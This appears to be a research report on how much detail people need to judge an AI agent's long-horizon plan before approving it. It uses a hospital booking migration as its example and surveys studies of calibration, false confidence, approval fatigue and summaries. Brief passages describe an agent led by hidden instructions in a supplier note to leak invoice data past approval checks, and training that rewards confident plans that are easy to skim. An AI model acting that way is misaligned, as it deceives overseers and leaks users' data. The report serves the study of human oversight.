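# How much detail people need to judge the outcomes of an AI-proposed plan

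## What an overseer judges, and the forms a preview can take

An AI agent is software that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it without a person directing every step. Developers build today's agents on large language models and connect them to tools for searching the web, running code, sending messages, making bookings and paying for things. These tools also widen the range of possible mistakes. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues) gives the example of a shopping agent that spends money in ways its user never intended, or leaks the user's card number.

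With a short task, the user sees the result in seconds and can reword the request and try again. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, studied how 16 professionals write instructions for AI work that lasts hours or days. Trial and error is impractical at that length, so people have to anticipate ambiguities and errors before the work begins. This is even harder with a long-horizon plan, meaning a plan of many dependent steps whose results appear long after someone approves it.

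The overseer is the person who approves, changes or rejects the plan before the agent carries it out. In the interface that *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes, the user reads the agent's proposed steps, can edit them, and must press an "Accept Plan" button or type "accept" before the agent proceeds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that nobody can approve each action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at set points, matched to the risk and reversibility of what the agent is about to do. Approval of a whole plan is one such point, and people seem to take it more seriously than approval of a single action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for permission to take one action. These figures don't show whether users reject the right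 plans.

In this report, a preview is what the overseer sees about a plan's expected results before deciding. Some writers use the word more narrowly. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a "plan preview" shows the intended workflow, meaning the plan's steps rather than its results.

### One approval, three judgements

Suppose a hospital with 40 outpatient clinics books appointments on an old computer system, and an AI agent proposes a 12-step plan to move the clinics to a new one in nine months. The agent would (1) list every booking rule in use, (2) merge duplicate patient records, (3) configure the new system, (4) connect it to medical records and billing, (5) copy the existing appointments across, (6) arrange training for the clerks, (7) run a pilot in two clinics, (8) fix the problems found in the pilot, (9 to 11) move the other clinics in three waves, and (12) switch off the old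 system. The hospital's head of outpatient services is the overseer and must approve or reject the plan.

Approving a plan involves several judgements, beginning with whether the steps are sound. Step 5 goes wrong if step 2 has left two records for the same patient, and somebody who knows the old database can check for that from the plan alone. How much they can check depends on how detailed the agent's plan is. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level instruction. In the hospital's case, that error might be a wrong date format in the program that copies the appointments.

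The overseer also has to judge what will probably happen, including whether the move finishes in month nine, how long callers wait in the weeks after each wave, and how many patients miss an appointment. These outcomes depend on clerks, patients and a software supplier, and the plan says very little about them, so the result can be poor even if every step is sound.

The overseer also has to judge whether the hospital wants that result. The new system might shorten the telephone queue by moving most bookings to a website, and patients over 80 might come less often. Even a perfect forecast would not settle the decision, because it depends on whom the hospital means to serve. Bansal and colleagues describe an agent that mistakes a business trip for a holiday and books scenic flights and a resort far from the meeting. Those bookings could all go through exactly as planned and still be wrong for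 the trip.

Even in short tasks, judging an action and judging its outcome can lead to different answers. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the file. The agent's final request, to send the file to the auditor, passes every check on the tool, the recipient and the file name, even though the file contains more than the totals the user allowed.

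An approver has to make all these judgments together. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, say an approver must assess each decision as an expert in the task, guard against unintended outcomes and keep track of a plan with many steps, and they argue that current interfaces do little to help. Petridis and colleagues suggest dividing the work between rough drafts, to help users find out what result they want, and end-to-end test runs, to show them whether the approach works. At the hospital, however, a test run can cover only the pilot in two clinics. The approver has to predict the rest, and a preview is most useful there because people often misjudge how a written plan will turn out.

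### Previewing the hospital plan

A preview's predictions can come from a planner's judgement or from a world model, which predicts what happens after given actions. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the simple example of a web agent about to click "Purchase". The agent first gets a simulated version of the page that would follow, and revises its plan if that page shows an error or an unintended charge. The same principle applies to nine months in 40 clinics, though that is much harder to simulate than one web page.

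A brief summary is a preview of a few sentences or paragraphs that gives the expected course and result. For the hospital (all the figures here are invented) it might read:

> The hospital moves all 40 clinics to the new system within nine months, starting with a two-clinic pilot. Callers wait longer for a few weeks after each wave, then less than they do today. The share of missed appointments stays about the same.

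A detailed simulation follows one course of events closely, in text, pictures or animation. One passage from it could be:

> At 7.40 on the Monday of week 23, the eye clinic opens the new booking screen for the first time. By ten o'clock, 31 callers are waiting because the screen requires a referral number that the hospital's old letters did not include. A supervisor finds a workaround on Wednesday, and the queue clears by Friday.

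Sampled scenarios are several concrete outcomes that a computer draws at random from a model of what might happen. Here are the first three of twenty:

> In run 1, all three waves finish on time, and missed appointments stay at 6%. In run 2, the link to billing fails in the second wave, and the hospital pays for both systems until month twelve. In run 3, duplicate records remain after the clean-up, 400 patients get no reminder, and the move ends in month ten.

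These previews differ in how many futures they show and how much detail they give about each. The summary describes one future briefly, the simulation describes one in great detail, and the scenarios describe many briefly. If the overseer will read only a limited amount, more detail about each future leaves room for fewer futures. For example, 600 words can describe one week at the eye clinic in detail, or twenty outcomes in thirty words each.

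A single simulated future doesn't show how likely different outcomes are. The simulation above could be one of the twenty runs, written out at length, and a reader couldn't tell whether it was typical or the worst. An overseer who sees all twenty can count how many finish late. If six end after month nine, the model's estimated chance of a late finish is roughly 30%. That estimate is useful to the hospital only to the extent that the model resembles the hospital.

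A preview can mix these forms. For example, a summary can include a figure drawn from many runs, such as "seven chances in ten of finishing on time". Planners also write constructed scenarios, a few contrasting futures that they choose deliberately, so the number that share an outcome doesn't indicate how likely it is. No known study has compared summaries, simulations and sampled scenarios on long AI plans, so most of the evidence about them comes from shorter tasks and other fields.

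### Calibration and discrimination

A preview works if the overseer judges better with it than without it. The quality of judgment has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the plans that an overseer gives a 70% chance of success should succeed. Discrimination is the ability to tell good plans from bad ones, whatever the level of confidence.

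Suppose ten plans come up for approval, and five of them would succeed. The table shows how three overseers might score.

| Stated chance of success | Plans that succeed | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for all ten | 5 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% for five, 20% for five | 4 of 5, 1 of 5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 100% for five, 0% for five | 4 of 5, 1 of 5 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

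The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) splits the score into components in a standard way. Calibration error is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the success rate among plans given that probability. Resolution, which measures discrimination, is the average squared difference between those success rates and the overall success rate. When half of all plans succeed, the Brier score equals 0.25 plus calibration error minus resolution.

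An overseer who answers 50% for every plan is perfectly calibrated but no help. Someone who answers only 100% or 0% sorts the plans exactly as well as someone who answers 80% or 20%, but overstates the case. Overstatement is easier to correct, because a hospital that kept records could learn to read this person's "100%" as 80%, but it could not rank plans that were all given the same number.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) ran into that limit in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They rescaled the confidence ratings of people and of an AI model to fit observed accuracy, then used the ratings to choose whose answer to take on each question. The combination was right 69.3% of the time, against 68.9% for the model alone. The gain was small partly because the model's confidence was about the same on the questions it got right as on those it got wrong, and partly because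 there were few questions that people got right and the model got wrong.

Measuring either property takes many outcomes, and long-horizon plans produce them slowly. An overseer who approves four nine-month plans a year will wait a long time for a meaningful score. Researchers and designers are therefore tempted to use things they can measure sooner, such as how sure people feel, how well they like the preview or how fast they decide.

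### Confidence, satisfaction and speed

False confidence is a rise in confidence without an equal rise in accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example. Twelve reviewers judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct. For half the tasks they had an ordinary record of the agent's steps, and for the other half they had a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. With the new display, the average time per task fell from 233 to 221 seconds and accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which is two more correct verdicts out of 48. But when reviewers accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. The study is small and concerns finished work rather than plans, so it is more useful as an example of false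 confidence than as a measure of the size of the effect.

Satisfaction can mislead in the same way. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people judged whether the fat content of a plate of food passed a given level, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Sixty-five of them saw the advice explained in two ways, with a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised and with photographs of plates it classed as similar. Most preferred the ingredient lists (63%) and had more trust in the AI that gave them (65%). But when the advice was wrong, people answered correctly 48% of the time with the lists and 63% with the photographs. A repeat of the experiment gave the same main results. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), a study of design features that push people to think analytically about an AI's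 advice, also found a trade-off between how much people liked and trusted a system and how well they did with it. An overseer may likewise be pleased with a summary because it contains nothing worrying.

A fast decision doesn't show that an overseer judged well. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 approval decisions, each volunteer using one of four displays. Volunteers with the barest prompt took a median of 16 seconds and approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Two fuller displays added the user's original instructions and the history of the task. Volunteers using them took 33 and 39 seconds and approved 24% and 33% of the unsafe requests, respectively. Slower decisions are not necessarily better, since these two displays contained the same facts and the one with faster decisions had the lower rate of unsafe approvals, though chance could explain that difference.

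In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a fault the study's built-in checks did not reveal. People who dealt with the fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who missed it spent 5.8, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. In 79% of the misses, the person rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5. An observer therefore can't tell from a quick, confident approval whether the preview was clear or the overseer barely read it.

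### Learning from human feedback

Judgements of this kind can also shape later AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three steps. People compare two outputs and pick the better one; developers use those choices to train a reward model that scores outputs; and they then train the AI system to earn high scores, with a penalty if it drifts too far from its original behaviour. In the usual version, the chance that a person prefers one output depends on the difference between the two scores, with 50% for a tie and about 73% for a one-point lead. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces the method to Christiano and colleagues, who trained game-playing and robotic agents on human choices in 2017, and to Ouyang and colleagues, who applied it to large language models in 2022. The reward model learns only from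 people's choices. If people compare two nine-month plans before either has begun, their choice rests on a guess about the results, and training rewards whatever made them expect good ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a similar effect with everyday approvals. If developers count a tired overseer's quick approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim.

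## What people can tell from a written plan

A preview is worth making only if people misjudge plans without one, so it matters how well they judge an ordinary written plan. AI agents' long-horizon plans are so new that few records exist of what overseers expected and what happened afterwards. Research proposals are a reasonable substitute because they describe months of work in a few pages, experts rate them before the work begins, and the results later show whether the experts were right.

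### Research proposals before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, followed 43 natural language processing (NLP) proposals from the first ratings to the finished experiments. Each proposed a new way to word and arrange the instructions given to a language model. Human researchers wrote 19 of the proposals, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. Experts scored them from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including how effective they expected the method to be.

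Si and colleagues then assigned each proposal at random to a researcher, who didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written it. The researchers each spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details, such as the test data, but had to keep the proposed method. Finally, 58 experts scored the finished projects, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

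The AI proposals had an average expected effectiveness of 6.00 before the work and an average effectiveness score of 4.13 afterwards. The averages for the human proposals were 4.83 and 4.78. The experts seem to have expected too much of the AI proposals in particular. People who review finished papers may be stricter than people who review proposals, and the overall score of the human ideas did fall by 0.63. But general strictness would have lowered the effectiveness scores of both groups, and the score of the human ideas barely changed. The AI ideas were not necessarily worse than the human ones, because the difference between the two groups after the work was small enough to be due to chance.

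The human proposals' average score stayed steady, so experts were about right on average, but they showed almost no discrimination between better and worse ones. The correlation between a human proposal's expected effectiveness and its score after the work was 0.02, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For AI proposals it was 0.17. The correlation for excitement among the AI proposals was −0.32, so the ones that excited experts most at the start tended to excite them less at the end.

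These correlations are imprecise. With 24 proposals, a measured value of 0.17 is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.54. Reviewers also disagree with one another, which lowers the correlation even if each review is sensible. The experts could have had moderate skill that the study was too small to detect, but they probably weren't very good at picking the best proposals.

The written reviews help explain why. Many of the experts who read only the proposal assumed that the method would work and asked whether the result would then be interesting. One of them wrote, "This is pretty hard to predict." The experts who read the finished papers saw weak results. They also saw missing comparisons with established methods and heavy computing requirements, two problems that the reviews of the proposals had hardly mentioned.

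A more careful reading would have caught some of the problems. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that didn't exist, and another named two datasets that lacked the information its experiments needed. A reviewer had also been impressed by the second proposal's plan to recruit native speakers of several languages to rate the results. The researcher who carried out the project used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers made similar substitutions in 6 of the 24 AI projects, usually to save time and money. The gap between AI and human proposals remained when Si and colleagues left out those six, so it has other causes too. But an overseer can easily approve a plan because of a step that somebody later drops. At the hospital, the promised training for clerks could be dropped if money ran short.

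The study resembles the overseer's problem in that the proposals were written, the work took weeks, and nobody knew the result in advance. But all the proposals were for prompting techniques that one person could test within three months, and the experts were scoring research ideas rather than deciding whether to let an agent act.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

Asking people which of two methods will work better tests their forecasts more clearly than asking for a score from 1 to 10, because the answer is either right or wrong. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of methods from published papers that had compared them on at least three standard tests. They described each method without its results and asked 25 NLP researchers to pick the one that had performed better. Five researchers judged each pair in their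 own area, taking about nine minutes per judgement.

The majority of the five was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The best researcher in each area did better, with a combined 60%, but Wen and colleagues identified those people by their scores on the same 45 pairs, so some of them may just have been lucky.

The researchers didn't agree much with each other either. An individual's answer matched the majority 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would match theirs about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

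Experts would probably do better on an average pair than they did here. Wen and colleagues chose the 45 pairs as a challenging subset, and their AI system was right on 64.4% of them, compared with 77% of the full set of 1,585. The sample is also small, so if the 45 pairs represent many others of similar difficulty, the majority's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%.

In pairs where the more mathematically complex idea lost, the complexity often misled the experts. The AI system was right on 73.8% of such pairs in the full set, compared with 79.7% of pairs where the more mathematical idea won. Complexity may still be a useful clue in general, even though relying on it leads to errors in pairs where the more complex idea lost. It is probably a weaker clue in an AI agent's plan, because a language model can add technical detail to a good or bad plan in seconds, whereas a human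 researcher who includes a difficult derivation has usually spent time on the problem.

People can sometimes tell whether a result is predictable. *SciPredict* (2026) tested AI models on 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, and compared them with experts in the relevant specialism. The experts got about 20% right, and the best models got between 14% and 26%. The experts also rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. They were right on 80% of the questions they rated most feasible and 5% of those they rated least feasible. The models were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

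This result is more encouraging than the false confidence of reviewers who accepted an agent's wrong answers. The scientists may have done better because they had to consider whether they could know the answer, and did so in their own narrow field. An overseer could likewise consider which effects of a plan they can predict. For example, the head of outpatient services might be able to predict how clerks will react to a new screen but have no idea how a supplier will handle the link to billing. A preview would then be most useful for the billing link.

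### What newer AI forecasters can do

AI models have become considerably better at these forecasts. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small language model on the results of thousands of past comparisons. The model picked the better of two new NLP ideas 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a much larger general model without this training. Another version picked correctly in 67.5% of the full set of pairs that Wen and colleagues built.

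These percentages understate the models' lead over the experts. Both research teams showed each pair to the model twice, with the order reversed, and gave credit only if it chose the right idea both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. The human experts judged each pair once, so guessing would give them 50%. Training on past results has limits, though. On pairs from outside NLP, none of the models Mule and colleagues tested was right more than half the time, although the best came close to half.

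The latest general models can forecast without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. The models intended half the changes to improve the score and half to worsen it, but many did the opposite. Five models then predicted the score after each of 269 changes. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, was right about whether the score would improve or worsen in 82% of cases, and the others were right in 69% to 78%.

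The size of the change was harder to predict. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions shared about half their variance with the real changes. All five models underestimated large changes, and when the real change was two standard deviations, the best model typically predicted about 1.2. An overseer relying on these forecasts would often know whether a change would help, but would worry too little about the rare change with a very large effect. Forecast quality also varied widely between tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5's shared variance at 94% on one task and 39% on another.

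Bansal, Pareja and colleagues also varied how much detail the models received. Some forecasts used only a description of the idea, others added the exact changes to the code, and others added a description of the data with its first 20 rows. Claude Opus 5.5 clearly did better with all of this information than with the description of the idea alone. For the other models, the differences were small enough to be noise. So extra detail about a plan can improve a forecast, but only if the forecaster can use it. This experiment had no human forecasters, and people have less time than a model to read code.

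The agent that wrote a plan may not forecast its results any better than another model that reads the plan, even though the agent has already studied the problem. In *rTaste* (2026), six AI models each read a recent NLP paper, did their own reading and searching, proposed small experiments and forecast the results. Their forecasts were not measurably better than those of a model that had read only the original paper and the proposals. The study ran each condition once, so it could have missed a modest advantage.

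Forecasting a result is also a different skill from reacting to results as they arrive. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts the same research problems. They chose experiments one at a time and received a report on each before choosing the next. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best human attempt in less than half the computing time, although that estimate is highly uncertain. The hospital's overseer has to decide before receiving any such report, including the one from the pilot.

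All these forecasters learned or showed their skill on experiments with a fixed test and a numerical score, which is the main reason for the hospital to be cautious about them. Thousands of results have been published for NLP methods, but there are far fewer records of hospitals moving their clinics to a new booking system, and fewer still that include how long callers waited.

### Sound and flawed plans

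Many faults in an AI agent's plan, unlike those in a research proposal, don't depend on an uncertain future. A step may be missing, or may not do what the user asked. People might notice such faults more easily. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online, who worked with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation. For each task, the agent wrote a plan of more than ten steps and then carried it out. Three of the plans were sound, and three had flaws.

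Participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. An answer scored 1 if the person trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted a plan with a lower one, and 0 otherwise. Three of the six original plans were sound and three were flawed, so someone who trusted all six would average 0.50, as would someone who distrusted all six. Participants averaged 0.50, and the figures for each task show that they trusted nearly every plan.

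The table below gives the share of people who trusted each plan, among the 127 participants who could not edit it. The last column shows how often the agent reached the right result without human involvement.

| Task | Original plan | Trusted the plan | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
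| Set and change an alarm | Sound | 96% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 85% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, about 87% of these participants trusted a plan whether it was flawed or sound, so their answers gave no indication of which plans were flawed.

The currency task shows how people can miss a fault in a plan. The user asked the agent to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into a single step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one out. Participants had learned about this limit in a tutorial, but anyone who had forgotten it would have thought the plan covered the whole request.

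The quality of the plan also didn't reliably predict the result. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but when the agent carried it out, it usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The plan for the credit card bill was flawed but usually led to the right result. This complicates the trust measure, because participants who trusted the credit card plan lost the point even though the outcome would probably have been correct. Scoring participants on results instead would not have helped them much. The agent reached the right result about 54% of the time when it worked alone, so someone who trusted every plan would have judged about 54% of the outcomes correctly.

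People's trust depended more on how risky a task felt than on how good the plan was. Trust had a correlation of −0.29 with perceived risk and 0.06 with plan quality. Even the 0.06 may partly reflect risk, because all three flawed plans were for the tasks that people saw as riskier. Being suspicious of risky tasks is sensible, but it doesn't help an overseer tell a good plan for a risky task from a bad one.

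Being able to edit a plan is of limited value to people who can't tell what is wrong with it. Another 121 participants could edit the plans, and 104 of them changed at least one. Their edits slightly improved the currency plan, from 2.0 to about 2.3 on a five-point scale, but made all three sound plans worse. In one group, for example, the average rating of the alarm plan fell from 5.0 to 4.3.

The agent in this experiment ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than today's models. Current agents would make fewer such mistakes, but people might not be any better at finding the ones that remain. The participants also had little at stake, since they earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result and no real money left anyone's account.

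People do better when they can check every step against fixed rules. In Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, 30 participants judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms with two grippers. A plan is wrong if, for example, it tells the robot to leave room 1 when the robot is in room 3, or if a ball ends up in the wrong place. Half the plans from the language model were wrong. With no help, participants judged an average of 1.52 out of two plans correctly, or 76%.

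When the plans came with an explanation, the average score rose to 1.76, or 88%, and participants' trust in the planner stayed about the same. The researchers had written the explanations themselves and included the verdict in each one, so participants could earn a perfect score simply by believing what they read. A typical explanation stated that the plan was wrong because the robot had failed to move a certain ball. The experiment shows that most people will accept a correct verdict when it comes with a reason. It doesn't show whether an explanation without the verdict would help them find a fault themselves. An agent's own explanation could also contain a wrong verdict.

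Chen and colleagues also let participants have the model rewrite the plan from a point they chose. With this option, accuracy fell to 69%, while average trust rose from 3.85 to 4.45 on a seven-point scale. The study was so small that both changes could be due to chance. If they are real, people may take being able to revise a plan as a sign that the new version is right.

People can check the merging of duplicate records at the hospital in a similar way, but no rule determines how many patients will miss an appointment. The experts' record with research proposals is more relevant evidence for that part of the decision.

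### Rejection rates and approval fatigue

Outside experiments, companies rarely know which plans were flawed, but they can count how many their users reject. Anthropic's users, for example, rejected 39% of plans and 3% of single permission requests. These rates don't measure how well people review, because careful and careless reviewers can reject the same share.

Suppose 100 plans come up for approval, 30 of them would turn out badly, and two overseers each have a rejection rate of 39%. The first rejects 27 of the bad plans and 12 of the good ones, and so makes the right decision 85 times. The second picks 39 plans to reject at random. That overseer will reject about 12 bad plans and 27 good ones, and make the right decision about 55 times.

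The rejection rate is even harder to interpret because people reject plans for different reasons. A user may turn down a sound plan after thinking of a better goal, or because one detail needs changing before work starts. A low rate can also be correct, since a perfect reviewer would reject only 3% of permission requests if 3% were harmful. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

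Measuring how accurately people judge permission requests requires knowing which requests are bad. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a specially built environment and, in each session, changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and testers refused only six of those it let through.

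The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own projects, where a deleted file is a real loss, though knowing that someone was evaluating them might have made them more careful. The company also used the results to argue for making its automatic check the default. Neither percentage accounts for false alarms, so a useless check that blocked every command would still catch 100% of the dangerous ones.

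Still, 13.6% is very low for commands meant to be obviously dangerous, and repetition seems to be part of the reason. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Paying less attention after many similar requests is often called approval fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways. But the behaviour of Claude Code's ordinary users also fits this explanation. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some time switched off permission requests or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete files.

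An overseer who approves one nine-month plan a quarter won't tire the way people who face dozens of requests a day do. But one bad step in a long plan may be hard to notice among many good ones. The participants in He and colleagues' experiment saw only six plans each, and those who could not edit them still distrusted only about 13% of the flawed ones, almost the same as the testers' 13.6%. The match is probably a coincidence, given how different the tasks were, but the low rate in the experiment suggests that asking for fewer approvals will not by itself make people notice what is wrong with a plan.

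## Brief summaries: what they make clear and what they leave out

Participants in He and colleagues' experiment read plans of more than ten steps and trusted most of the flawed ones. One remedy is to give the overseer less to read. A three-sentence summary can state a plan's finishing date, cost and expected effect on patients, and a busy head of outpatient services will probably read all of it. But this only works if its writer chose the right three things to include, and much of the research in favour of brevity comes from settings where that choice was easy.

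### Choosing a hospital with less information

In *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers*, Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2007) examined how the presentation of hospital ratings affects people's choices. In three studies, 303 working-age adults read comparisons of hospitals, answered questions about them and chose a hospital.

In the first study, people who got less information better understood the important facts about cost and quality and were more likely to choose a higher-quality hospital. In the second, the researchers made only the more important measure easier to evaluate, which also led to better choices. In the third, they arranged the figures so that a higher number meant a better hospital, and both comprehension and choices improved. The benefits were greatest for people with weaker number skills.

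Only the first of these studies shortened anything. The other two made the comparison easier to read, so the effort of reading may matter more than the length. An interview in Healthcare Innovation's *Considering the Confused Healthcare Consumer* describes a similar pattern for health insurance. People were 14% more likely to choose a high-value plan when they saw a summary of its costs instead of five separate figures. Putting the quality ratings beside the costs instead of above them made about as much difference (15%).

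Shorter comparisons seem easier to understand, but they don't always lead to better decisions. *Understanding and using comparative healthcare information* reports a later experiment on choosing hospitals. People who saw seven aspects of quality understood the information less well than people who saw three, though they found it more useful. Unlike in the earlier work, no particular amount of information led people to choose the best hospital most often.

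People's requests for detail are also a poor guide to how much they need. *How do healthcare consumers process and evaluate comparative healthcare information?* found in interviews that people called a lot of information important but seldom used it when they decided.

The researchers in the hospital studies knew which hospital was better and which facts mattered most, so they could safely leave out the rest. With a nine-month plan, nobody knows beforehand which facts will matter. The ratings also described how existing hospitals perform, whereas a preview describes predicted results.

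### Short and detailed decision aids

Patients choosing a treatment face a problem closer to the overseer's, because they must decide before knowing how it will turn out. A patient decision aid explains the decision, the options and their likely benefits and harms, and often helps patients work out which outcomes matter most to them. Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, has reviewed these aids several times.

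The 2014 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Légaré and colleagues) covered 115 trials with 34,444 people making real decisions. In 19 of the trials, people with a more detailed aid scored 5.5 points higher on a 100-point knowledge scale than people with a simple one. In 42 trials that compared an aid with usual care, the gain was 13.3 points. Having an aid at all therefore seems to matter more than having a detailed one, although these averages come from different sets of trials.

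Extra detail sometimes changed what people chose. In three trials about hormone therapy for the menopause, people with the detailed aid were 27% less likely to choose the treatment than those with a simple one. If 30 in every 100 women with a simple aid chose it, about 22 would choose it with a detailed one, though the true figure could be from 17 to 29. For other decisions, the effect on choices varied. These findings don't show that the detailed aids led to better choices, and Stacey and colleagues concluded that little is known about how much detail an aid needs.

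Stating probabilities had a clearer benefit. Across 19 trials, people whose aid included probabilities were 82% more likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. If 30 in 100 people would have an accurate idea without the probabilities, about 55 would with them. Probabilities take up little space, so a brief summary can include them.

A few figures can make a large difference to how people judge a risk. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes two leaflets for the same contraceptive pill, one for doctors and one for patients. People who read the doctors' leaflet estimated the overall death rate at 1 in 2,000. People who read the patients' leaflet estimated it at 1 in 40,000, apparently because that leaflet gave some typical rates of death and illness.

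The latest edition of the Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 trials with 107,698 people and 71 different decisions. Aids raised knowledge by 11.9 points and nearly doubled the share of people with an accurate idea of the risks. They probably also helped more people make an informed choice that matched their values. People who used an aid regretted their decisions about as much as people who didn't. This edition compares aids only with usual care, so it strengthens the case for giving people a preview but doesn't show how long the preview should be.

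Some aids also include stories from earlier patients. The main results of the two Cochrane editions don't separate aids with stories from aids without them. The nearest evidence comes from hospital report cards. People picked the hospital with the best clinical results 51.4% of the time when the cards included patients' comments and 49.7% of the time when they didn't, a difference that chance could explain. The effect of the comments varied with people's education and the format of the ratings. A story about how a treatment turned out also differs from a comment about a hospital's service, because the story could make one outcome seem more likely than it is.

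### Causes missing from the list

A reader can't tell from a summary what its author left out. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied this problem with fault trees, diagrams that sort the things that could go wrong into categories. Theirs covered the reasons a car might fail to start.

As Slovic and colleagues recount, one group of college students saw a tree with six named categories and a seventh called "all other problems". Two more groups saw trees with three of the named categories removed. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each category they saw. The table gives their average answers.

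| Cause | Full tree | Tree without starting, ignition and mischief | Tree without battery, fuel and engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "All other problems" after a full adjustment | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

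Students who saw no starting, ignition or mischief category should have counted those failures under "all other problems", raising that category to 46.8. They put it at 14.0, so they moved only about a sixth of the missing failures there and assigned most of the rest to the categories they could see. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. Similarly, a summary of a plan that leaves out some causes of failure may lead an overseer to underestimate the overall chance of failure.

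Experience helped somewhat when the researchers repeated the test with car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Mechanics who saw the full tree put "all other problems" at 6.0, while those who saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief categories put it at 21.5, when a full adjustment would have been 44.1. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing failures into "all other problems". *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also found that people who knew more about the subject adjusted better but still not fully.

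The right answer in these experiments is the average estimate of people who saw the full tree, not a count of real breakdowns. The results therefore show that people's estimates are inconsistent, but they don't show how often ignition problems cause breakdowns.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test three of the possible reasons for the error: the missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure what "all other" includes, or they may trust that the tree covers the main causes. That trust would be reasonable if a careful expert drew the tree, but less so if it was drawn by a planner with an interest in getting approval.

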